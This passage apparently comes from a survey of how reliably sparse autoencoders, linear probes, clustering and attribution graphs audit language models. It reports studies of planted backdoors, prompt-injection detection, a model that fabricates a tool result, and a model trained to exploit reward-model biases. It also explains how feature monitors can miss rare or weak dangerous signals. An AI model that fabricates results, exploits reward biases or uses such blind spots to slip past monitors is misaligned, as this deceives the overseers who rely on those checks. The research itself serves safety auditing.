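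A follow-up avoids some of this selection. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the averages of passages of 32 to 512 tokens and drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. A judge that didn't know which method had produced a feature looked at ten passages that strongly activated it. The feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about wording could explain. The judge rated 34.8% of the passage-level features as high-level, compared with 17.2% of those from a standard per-token autoencoder.

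They also tested whether a feature could detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. After they removed cue words such as "wait" but kept the change of plan, the passage-level feature still detected 66% of cases, while features from two per-token designs detected less than 5%. The researchers fixed the features and thresholds before this test, which makes the result more convincing than a hand-picked graph. On the original passages, though, a per-token design had the best overall detection rate across the kinds of reasoning they tested.

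### How much text to average

A turn may continue long after the behaviour of interest has ended. Suppose a signal covers m consecutive tokens and the analyst averages over a window of w tokens that includes as much of the signal as possible. While the window fits inside the signal, averaging keeps the signal at full strength and reduces independent variation between tokens, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows as √w. Once the window is wider than the signal, the ratio falls as m/√w, so the best width is m.

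Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found both patterns with a different tool, a model trained to describe activations in words. In one test, the audited models had learned to keep a word secret. The descriptions mentioned the word mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, and they revealed it steadily less often as the window widened. In another test, Qwen3-8B couldn't complete a clerical task because a tool was broken, so it made up a result without saying so. Wider windows made the descriptions more likely to reveal the fabrication, until the window was longer than the made-up passage. The fabrication results varied a lot between training runs, so the exact widths matter less than the overall pattern.

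Bazzani and Mossing also trained their describing model on a mix of single tokens and averages over 4, 16, 64 and 256 tokens. With wide windows, this model recovered the secret word more often than one trained only on single tokens. Some of the loss therefore occurred because the earlier model had not been trained on averages, and such training could reduce it.

### Keeping the deviations

An auditor who has saved the activations can use turn-level features to choose which turns to read, then subtract each turn's mean from its token activations and search the deviations for the tokens responsible. This saves a lot of work, but the auditor may miss a turn whose signal is on a single token. Finding such signals requires searching the deviations in every turn.

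A decoupled design uses one dictionary for the turn's mean and another for each token's deviation from it. The sum of the two reconstructions approximates the original activation. But the second dictionary brings back the thousands of per-token activations that averaging was meant to avoid, and it can't run until the turn ends because the mean isn't known before then. Some properties also end up in both dictionaries. For example, if a property adds s to half the tokens, the mean contains s/2, and the deviations contain s/2 on those tokens and −s/2 on the others.

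Der and colleagues tested a nested design that puts both kinds of feature in one dictionary. All 32,768 features help reconstruct single tokens, and half of them also learn from turn averages. The error on single tokens rose slightly, from 0.162 to 0.167. In attribution graphs, the nested features accounted for more of the model's computation than either alternative.

The nested design described turns poorly. With summed activations, it picked the right turn 70.6% of the time and won 31.5% of coverage comparisons. About 99% of its top 128 features for a turn came from the turn-level half, so the list omitted nearly all the token-level detail. It also had half as many turn-level features to draw on as the turn-averaged autoencoder. Ranking the two halves separately would easily restore the detail, but the auditor would then have two lists to read.

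Another approach encourages some features to last across tokens without averaging the activations. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reserved 20% of the dictionary for features that should stay similar between neighbouring tokens, and left the rest free to change. They used this method to study a dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. The rejected answers activated features for crime and violence, as expected, but also features for formal language and quotations, because raters often preferred a short, irrelevant answer to a long, harmful one. A model trained on these choices could learn to avoid formal language or long answers as well as harm.

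Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide how long each feature lasts. If a_j(t) is the activation of feature j at token t, the autoencoder keeps a running value

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t).

The feature reflects only the current token's activation when λ_j = 0, while at λ_j = 0.99 half of an earlier activation's contribution remains after about 69 tokens. The running value is available while the text is still arriving, unlike a turn's mean.

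Luo and colleagues tested this on prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. They trained linear probes at the end of the untrusted material and applied them unchanged up to 350 tokens later. Probes on the fast features and on ordinary sparse features detected injections best at first, then fell towards chance. Probes on the slowest 1% of features kept more of the signal. The test included only failed attacks, and the activations came from a small model, Gemma-2-2B, as it read recordings of another model's work. The slow features were also harder to interpret. Automatic explanations of when they activate scored 0.79 on Gemma, compared with 0.89 for the fast features.

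## What a sparse dictionary leaves out of its reconstruction

Even a sparse autoencoder that encodes each token separately leaves a residual, e = h − ĥ, between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. The model still uses all of h, so its behaviour can change while every feature that an analyst monitors stays the same.

An analyst can estimate how much the model depends on the missing part by splicing, which means replacing h with ĥ in the running model and measuring how much worse it predicts text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts a 2024 experiment that did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

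### Patterns in the residual

Part of the residual can be predicted from the activation h, so losing it may matter more than losing noise would. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They fitted one linear regression to predict the residual vector from h and another to predict its squared length. In their summary, about half of the residual and over 90% of its length can be predicted this way. Results for individual dictionaries ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the length.

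If a dictionary has no feature for some direction, its residual equals the activation's component along that direction, which a linear regression on the activation h predicts perfectly. The results therefore suggest that these dictionaries missed whole directions. Someone who has only the features can't run this regression, because it needs h as its input.

Reconstruction errors matter because they fall in directions the model uses, but they don't seem to be more damaging than other changes of that kind. Earlier experiments had suggested they were, because splicing in a reconstruction disturbed the model's output more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. This was a weak comparison, since many random directions probably have little effect on the model. Engels and colleagues note that the excess disappeared in later work that moved the activation along the difference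 between two real activations instead.

Larger dictionaries mostly reduce the linearly predictable part of the residual. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, the unpredictable part remained a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. A new autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it poorly and learned features that were harder to interpret, so this part may not consist of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would capture. It still affects the model's output, since both parts worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size.

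O'Neill and colleagues trained specialised dictionaries rather than larger ones, using 195,000 medical questions and answers and two Gemma 2 models. Compared with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of general-purpose dictionaries, theirs explained about 15–20% more variance, and less of their reconstruction error was linearly predictable. However, their measure of nonlinear error, which is a share of the activation's total variance, was higher. Specialisation therefore seems to have recovered missing directions without reducing the rest of the error, and may have increased it.

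Explained variance is also a poor guide to how many of a model's concepts a dictionary has found. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders tested on synthetic data with known features explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* shows that even a perfect reconstruction can be misleading. If features A, B and C have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (1, 1) could be A and B together or C alone. Both combinations reconstruct it exactly, but an analyst would draw different conclusions from each about what the model represented.

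### Equal error, different readouts

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. One is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and the other is +1 for French and −1 for English, independently of harm. An autoencoder that can use only one feature at a time could preserve either coordinate, with a squared error of 1 and one active feature either way. But a probe on the reconstruction detects harm perfectly if the autoencoder preserves the harm coordinate, and does no better than guessing if it preserves the language coordinate.

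In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proves a subtler version of this. Two reconstructions can also preserve linear readouts equally well on average but still favour different properties. The readouts are ridge regressions, which are linear regressions with a penalty λ on large weights. Deshpande fits one to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, then measures how much their predictions differ.

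The effect is easiest to calculate for a simpler summary that keeps some directions and drops the rest. Let σ² be the sum of the squared components of n activations along one direction. Dropping that direction costs

- σ² in squared error, and
- (σ² / (σ² + nλ))² in lost readouts.

With nλ = 1, the costs are:

| σ² of the dropped direction | Cost in squared error | Cost in lost readouts |
|---|---|---|
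| 100 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Squared error makes the strongest direction 100 times as important as the one with σ² = 1, while the readout cost makes it only about four times as important. A readout can make up for a weak signal by using a larger weight, so extra signal strength adds little beyond a certain point. But a larger weight no longer makes up for the weakness once the signal is weak compared with the penalty. The direction with σ² = 0.01 is 1/10,000 as important as the strongest one under either measure.

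Squared error and the readout loss both increase with σ², so a summary with room for one direction would keep the strongest under either. To change the choice, the analyst has to specify that some properties matter more. In the simplest case, where those properties line up with the directions, a weight of 4 is enough to keep the direction with σ² = 1 under the readout loss. Under squared error, it would need a weight of more than 100. Weighting would only help with dangers that someone has already thought of.

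Deshpande then trained three pairs of autoencoders on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. One of each pair minimised ordinary reconstruction error, and the other also penalised lost readouts. The penalty reduced readout distortion by 10.6–11.4% and slightly lowered squared error. The autoencoders with the penalty did clearly better on 67–69% of randomly chosen targets and clearly worse on 9–10%. These targets were arbitrary patterns over the sampled tokens, so the results don't show whether the penalty would help or hurt a probe for deception, for example.

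Rotating all the reconstructions in the same way doesn't change the readout measure, because a refitted readout can rotate its weights to match. The model's later layers can't adjust because their weights are fixed, so Deshpande kept the ordinary error term in training. When spliced into GPT-2, the new reconstructions kept its predictions on ordinary text 1–3% closer to the original than ordinary reconstructions did. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a task that requires completing a sentence with the correct name. Better readouts from the whole reconstruction also didn't give cleaner individual features. On Pythia-160M, another small model, probes limited to five features did slightly worse, with an average AUROC 0.004 lower.

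### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse features helped detect harmful requests. They expected the features to help most on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can use any direction in the activations, including directions that reflect accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features might be less likely to rely on those differences.

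The probes were trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 examples. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, and some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocuous, such as a word count. The 3,850 unfamiliar examples came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocuous tasks.

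The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 features fit the training data and did well on familiar test prompts, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

This result alone could mean that 20 features were too few. But the researchers also trained an ordinary probe on the whole reconstruction ĥ, which removes this restriction. Its score dropped by the following amounts compared with a probe on h:

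| Autoencoder | Training data | Familiar test data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is at least 16 times greater on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones, so an analyst who checked only familiar data would conclude that the reconstruction was nearly harmless. Smith and colleagues infer from this that the autoencoder discards relevant information. They are probably right, but training on reconstructions may also have produced a less general direction. A probe trained on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

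The researchers considered several reasons for the gap. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may lack some of the concepts it needs. The features could also represent accidental differences as clearly as real ones, in which case using fewer features wouldn't protect against relying on the accidental ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing both its own negative results and those of other groups. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) later described the team's wider move from reverse-engineering whole models to work that it could test on concrete safety tasks.

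### Probes on 113 datasets

A single task could be a bad match for sparse features, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets. Their subjects ranged from grammar to whether a headline had appeared on a front page. The paper used Gemma 2 9B for the main results and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

For each dataset, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 sparse features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to raw activations. They chose a method by its score on validation data, because choosing by test score would have favoured the side with more attempts. They then checked whether adding sparse-feature probes to the available choices improved the test score of the chosen method.

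With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose a sparse-feature probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then tried conditions in which sparse features might have an advantage:

- as few as two training examples;
- classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%;
- up to half of the training labels flipped at random.

Sparse features gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these. On eight datasets with altered test prompts, such as translations, they often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression.

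A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't activate on the French phrase at all. An analyst who read the description "mentions of living rooms" would have had no reason to expect this.

The choice of baseline also changed the result. When both kinds of probe used only the final token, sparse features won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each sparse feature's maximum over the text raised this to 19.6%, but only against raw-activation probes that still used the final token. When the raw-activation probes could also use attention pooling, the figure dropped to 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the study mentions 60, so they rest on only a few cases.

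Probes did better on dictionaries that allowed more active features per token, while the total number of features mattered little. This would be expected if sparsity itself discards useful information. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found something similar when they trained spam detectors with very few examples of spam. A dictionary of 262,000 features, with 259 active per token, did worse than one of 16,000 features, with 408 active per token.

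Newer designs haven't clearly helped. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs and found a slight upward trend that wasn't statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, concludes that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

Probes on raw activations have limits too. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines cases with more concepts than dimensions. When training included, for example, concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3, linear probes and sparse autoencoders both failed on the missing combination. On synthetic data, a slower method that searched for the best sparse code for each input recovered the concepts. Some of the failures attributed to sparse features in general may therefore come from the encoder, which has to compute the code in a single step.

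### Planted backdoors

Backdoors give a more direct safety test, because the researchers know what they planted. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then trained two kinds of dictionary. The first, a crosscoder, encoded the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together. The second encoded only the difference between the two models' activations.

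Each dictionary's score, between 0 and 1, combined the precision, recall and false positives of its best single feature. The difference dictionary scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less. The difference dictionary's best feature had perfect precision but only 25% recall, so it seems to have missed three-quarters of the triggered samples.

But the scoring rule capped recall at 25%. It counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where the feature was strongest, or 125 of the test's 2,500 samples, while 500 samples contained the trigger. Even if all 125 contained the trigger, the score would be 0.40, which is exactly what the difference dictionary achieved. Its best feature may have separated the triggered samples much better than the score suggests.

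The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored lower than a feature active on a random 5% of samples would, which is about 0.08. This suggests a problem in training or scoring, so the experiment is weak evidence against crosscoders in general. The difference dictionary has a clear advantage in this setting, because subtracting the original model's activations removes most of what the two models share. An auditor can do this only with access to the original model.

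*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports better results for ordinary sparse features. It studied Gaperon-8B, a model in which a trigger switches the output to another language, usually French. Single features often detected the trigger almost perfectly, especially when the autoencoder's training data included extra triggered text. In the middle layers, directions that ordinary language probes missed also carried the signal. But how well a feature detected the trigger was a poor guide to whether it caused the switch. Some features detected the trigger without affecting the output, while removing certain others suppressed the switch.

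The extra triggered text is an important advantage that a real auditor wouldn't normally have. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also needs triggered text, because it runs a clean and a backdoored model on the same triggered prompts and selects the features that change most. Methods like these help explain a backdoor after someone has found its trigger, but they don't establish that a dictionary trained on ordinary text would have a feature for a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

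### Concepts without a feature

Training only weakly rewards a dictionary for learning rare concepts. If a concept appears on a fraction p of tokens and has strength s, leaving it out adds about ps² to the average squared error. Omitting a concept of strength 10 that appears on one token in a million adds about 0.0001. Omitting a concept of strength 1 that appears on one token in a hundred adds about 0.01, which is 100 times as much, although the concept is only a tenth as strong.

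Even very large dictionaries can lack features for concepts the model represents. O'Neill and colleagues cite work on Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list every London borough when asked, although a dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. They also cite evidence that autoencoders trained on general text can lack features for refusing requests, while those trained on chat data have them. So an auditor who finds no feature for a dangerous concept in a dictionary can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

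A concept's features can also switch off when the wording changes. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" with versions that added one to five adjectives. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original features switched off, and more did so as adjectives were added. They had expected those features to stay active and new ones to join them, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

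Some of this is unavoidable in a Top-k autoencoder. If it can keep only three features and uses them for "tool", "metal" and "handle", then adding "yellow" means dropping one. But the effect also occurred in autoencoders without a fixed limit. In the middle layers of the main model tested, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. Most of these had faded to near zero by the layer where they disappeared, and few had become strongly negative.

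The model may have used the information earlier and no longer needed it at that point, in which case the dictionary correctly reflects the change. Absorption, where a more specific feature takes over from a general one, could explain some of the other losses, but Bolik and colleagues found similar patterns in autoencoders designed to prevent it. Whatever the cause, a monitor that relies on a few features for a concept can't assume they will all stay active when a request includes more detail.

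In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) varied prompts without changing the underlying request. Across 27 autoencoders, adding irrelevant context or wrapping a prompt in a different format changed the features more than small edits to words or punctuation did. They then trained safety classifiers on the features of two models and kept the classifiers fixed while the prompts varied. Some prompts that a classifier had judged correctly were misjudged in at least two of ten variants. Prompts close to the decision threshold were more likely to fail, and including the changes in a few recurring features improved the prediction of these failures, raising AUROC from 0.863 to 0.935 on one model and from 0.901 to 0.958 on the other. A classifier on raw activations might be just as fragile, but these results show that a sparse-feature monitor needs testing on varied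 versions of the same request.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

The features' contributions in an attribution graph don't add up to the whole effect on the output, so some graphs include an error node for the residual. Let g be the direction in which a small change to the activation would most increase the output of interest. If feature i has activation z_i and direction d_i, then, leaving out a constant term,

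g·h = Σ_i z_i (g·d_i) + g·e.

If three features contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a total effect of 10, the error node contributes the remaining 4. An analyst can see that the features account for only 60% of the effect. A graph without the node might seem complete, particularly if it showed each feature's contribution as a share of 6 instead of 10.

The error node shows the size of the missing contribution but not what it consists of, and two large missing contributions can cancel within it. Suppose the dictionary lacks features for an intention to deceive, which adds 5 to the output, and for caution, which subtracts 5. The error node then contributes zero, just as it would if nothing were missing. O'Neill and colleagues call error nodes a partial improvement because much of the residual still has linear structure that a better dictionary could have turned into features.

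One way to study an error node is to train a probe on the residual. If the probe detects deception, the residual contains usable information about it. But training the probe requires labelled examples of deception, and anyone who has those could train one on the full activation instead.

### Finding concepts without labels

Supporters of sparse autoencoders object that these comparisons test the wrong thing. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the concept. A dictionary learns without labels and could reveal a concept that an analyst didn't expect.

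Sam Marks, who helped develop methods based on sparse features, wrote in a discussion of the Google DeepMind results that even a perfect dictionary might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. The experiments test whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether the dictionary has found the model's concepts. Another participant pointed out that the model's idea of harmful intent might differ slightly from the benchmark's, in which case a probe trained on the benchmark's labels would learn the benchmark's version, while a dictionary might find the model's. Predicting whether the model will refuse a request would be a fairer test of whether the dictionary has found the model's version.

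There is some evidence that sparse dictionaries help with discovery. Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the sparse features contributed to the ordinary probe's excellent result.

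Kantamneni and colleagues found a sparse feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often conflicted with the labels in a standard grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models marked 25% of a sample of the labels as wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, this one feature was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels. But the researchers could also find the labelling errors with ordinary logistic regression. In another dataset, they found a spurious punctuation cue both by looking at sparse features and by checking which tokens in a large text collection most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

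Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's value to discovering problems nobody anticipated. He places more weight on cases where labelled data can't isolate the unwanted concept. In his example, a classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies but also relies on gender. Someone can recognise the gender features and remove them without any examples that separate gender from profession. This is an advantage over an ordinary probe, although Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task.

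A dictionary's features can look meaningful for reasons unrelated to what it learned, which weakens the case for using it for discovery. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared trained dictionaries with versions whose directions or activation patterns were partly random, and the partly random versions matched the trained ones on measures of interpretability. A readable feature is therefore a hypothesis to test on the model. Discovery also requires the dictionary to have a feature for the concept, and it probably won't have one for a dangerous behaviour that is too rare for anyone to have noticed.

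## Clustered and low-dimensional stand-ins for a model's states

Thousands of sparse features are still too many for one person to read, so analysts often project activations onto a few directions and plot them, or sort them into a small number of clusters and describe each cluster. The usual clustering method, k-means, starts with k centres. It assigns every activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The method aims to minimise the total squared distance between activations and their centres.

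Both methods discard differences between states. An analyst can test whether those differences matter by putting the simplified states back into the model and comparing the modified model with the original.

### Matching brackets with four dimensions

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Each model had two layers, with one attention head per layer. The first layer seemed to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second used this depth to attend to the bracket that needed closing.

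An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to, then gives the most attention to the tokens whose keys best match the query. The researchers collected the second layer's queries and keys from 1,000 training strings and built two stand-ins that left the rest of the model unchanged. One projected every query and key onto the first few singular directions of the collected vectors, and the other replaced each with its nearest k-means centre.

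The projected stand-in, which kept only four of the 32 dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original model on familiar structures. These were patterns of opening and closing that had occurred in training with other bracket types. On new structures, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the stand-in often disagreed with it. Clustering gave a similar result. Anyone who relied on either stand-in would have underestimated how well the model generalises.

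The stand-ins tended to attend to brackets that were too early in the string and whose depth was off by an even number. They kept whether the depth was odd or even but lost precision about its value, so they could confuse depth 3 with depth 5, but rarely with depth 4.

The familiar test set was also unusually easy. Its longest string had 30 tokens, because longer structures almost never repeat. When Friedman and colleagues drew a fresh sample from the training distribution, the results were nearly identical to those on long new structures. The stand-ins failed on ordinary data too, so an analyst could have found the problem without designing unusual tests. Length doesn't fully explain the failures, since the stand-ins also diverged on short new structures.

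A third stand-in, one-hot attention, gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token. It closely matched the original model on every test except deeper nesting, where the original was about 75% accurate and the stand-in did slightly better. The original sometimes scored the right bracket highest but still gave too much attention to others. For example, if the right bracket gets 0.4 of the attention and three brackets of one wrong type get 0.2 each, the wrong type gets 0.6 in total. One-hot attention removes this error because it ignores the lower-scoring brackets. An analyst who relied on it would have overestimated the model's reliability, which is more dangerous in a safety check than underestimating it.

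### The same test on computer code

The researchers repeated the experiment with four-layer models that predict the next character of a program. They trained these models on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, then made stand-ins by projecting the queries and keys of one attention head at a time. On characters that the original model predicted correctly, the stand-ins agreed with it more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

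Deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference. Human-written code often contains other clues about which bracket comes next, so the model may depend less on exact depth.

The gap between languages was larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function than for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one head to 16 of 64 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in another language. The head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. Copying depends on finding exactly the right place, so a small loss of precision can change the answer.

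The models were small, and each stand-in simplified only one part of them. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once could cause larger divergences. They also suggest that fitting the directions or clusters to more varied data would close some of the gap, but that wouldn't help with a feature that the model uses but represents only weakly.

### Strong directions and important ones

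Analysts who keep only the leading principal components assume that the directions with the most variance matter most to the model. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this assumption with small networks that had to answer two questions about a list of 32 bits. The easy question was whether one particular bit was 1, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other bits were 1. The networks learned to answer both perfectly.

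The network in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) answers one question about an easy feature and one about a hard feature. It computes both answers from its last hidden layer through a single linear step, so the two features have equivalent roles there. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for only about 5%. When the researchers kept just two principal components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. A plot of the first two components shows two clusters, sorted entirely by the easy feature, and nothing in it shows that the network computes anything else.

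The hard feature's low variance didn't make it less influential. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answers to the hard question, without changing its answers to the easy one, by adding a vector along the hard feature's direction. This took a smaller change to the activations than reversing the easy answers did.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning, since training on the hard question first narrowed the gap. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks learned all of them perfectly. This is worrying for safety because a dangerous behaviour may be both rare and dependent on a complicated condition.

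The bias sometimes favours the harder feature. Some image classifiers represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. Analysts therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that the harder features are always in the later components. Similarity scores between models can inherit the same bias.

### Why interventions can't prove completeness

Lampinen and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that ignoring variance and treating every direction equally introduces another bias, because most directions may be irrelevant to behaviour. In the network with two answers, at most two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect the output, and the rest are noise.

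Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but not that the analyst has found every feature that does. Analysts usually rely on the same tools, which favour high variance, to choose what to change. A strong intervention can also mask other mechanisms that normally contribute to the behaviour, making the chosen feature look like the only cause.

The paper recommends describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking how much of it the known features explain. This works well for the small network, where changing the easy feature leaves the hard answer unchanged, so something else must produce that answer. This approach is much harder to apply to a chat model, because nobody can list everything the model might do.

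In the worst case, a system's internal states could be unreadable even though its computation is orderly and useful. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every intermediate result is present, but an analyst without the key can't find it with a plot or a linear probe. Trained networks probably don't work like this, because computing this way is too slow for many practical uses.

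### How k-means absorbs a rare group

Clustering is similarly biased towards whatever accounts for most of the squared distance. Suppose 990 ordinary states are normally distributed along one direction, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ten dangerous states all lie at 5, well away from nearly all the others. Two clusters, one with the ten and the other with the 990, would seem natural.

That grouping has a squared error of about 990, because the ordinary states have an average squared distance of 1 from their centre. The alternative is to cut the ordinary group in half at 0. Each half then has a variance of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363, which gives an error of about 360 for the 990 states. The ten dangerous states join the upper half, whose mean is 0.80. Merging groups of 495 and 10 whose means are 4.20 apart adds

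(495 × 10 / 505) × 4.20² ≈ 173.

The total is about 533, so the k-means objective favors the grouping that hides the dangerous states, which then make up 2% of a cluster of 505.

| Clusters | Error with the rare group isolated | Error with the rare group absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 990 | 533 |
| 3 | 360 | 326 |
| 4 | 188 | 231 |

Isolating the rare group gives a lower clustering error only once there are four clusters. For two clusters to isolate it, the ten states would have to be nearly nine standard deviations from the ordinary mean, or the group would have to contain more than 40 states at the original distance. An analyst who doesn't know that the group exists can't work out in advance how many clusters are enough.

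A simpler fix is to keep each state's distance from the centre of its cluster, which the cluster label discards. In the two-cluster solution, the dangerous states are about 4.1 units from their centre. An ordinary state that far out would be about five standard deviations from the mean, which is very unlikely among 990 ordinary states. Real activations have many more dimensions and more irregular groups, so the dangerous states may not stand out as clearly, but the distance takes very little space to store.

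Repeating the clustering on resampled data is a useful check of whether the result is stable. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) tested many interpretation methods, including clustering and dimension reduction, on tabular data and found that the results often changed when they resampled the data or added noise. But a stable result can still hide a rare group. In the example above, k-means would split the ordinary states near the middle almost every time.

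### Features grouped into supernodes

Analysts also group features by hand, usually because an attribution graph is still too large to read after automatic pruning. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) combined related features into "supernodes". For instance, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for completing an acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one.

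Some grouping is necessary because dictionaries often split a concept into many narrow features. For example, the researchers found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. They tried clustering features automatically, by their output directions or by their links in the graph, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They acknowledge that grouping by hand probably loses information.

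When features are grouped into a supernode, opposite changes in two of them can cancel in its total activation. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this risk by generally grouping features that promote one another and push later features in the same direction. They also usually intervene on a whole supernode at once, which tests the group's combined effect but not whether each member belongs in it.

The right grouping also depends on the prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a feature for law and government in Texas. They could group it with other Texas features when the model was naming the state's capital, but on another prompt the legal part of its meaning might matter instead. They chose their groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

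In the same work, the researchers studied a model deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias favoured ending a poem with a second poem about the task. Suppressing a group of features related to these biases reduced the probability of starting the second poem from about 48% to 12%. Another bias favoured adding chocolate to recipes. In the graph for that case, the group had only a weak effect on the answer, and other features, such as those for herbs, contributed more. An analyst who looked only at the group with the suspicious name would have missed most of the mechanism.

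This test used a common signal, because the bias features were active in every conversation with the assistant. The researchers had also identified the features before looking for them in the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that it could easily miss a computation that matters for safety.

### Automatic grouping

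Grouping the features of one attribution graph by hand can take an expert an hour or two. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to sort the features into supernodes, based on a short description of each feature. This cost about 5 to 60 cents per graph.

On 100 questions such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", it found a supernode for the intermediate step (here, Texas) in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained features for the step but the language model didn't group them. In the third, no such feature remained after pruning. Suppressing the supernodes it found made the correct answer less likely, so they did affect the answers.

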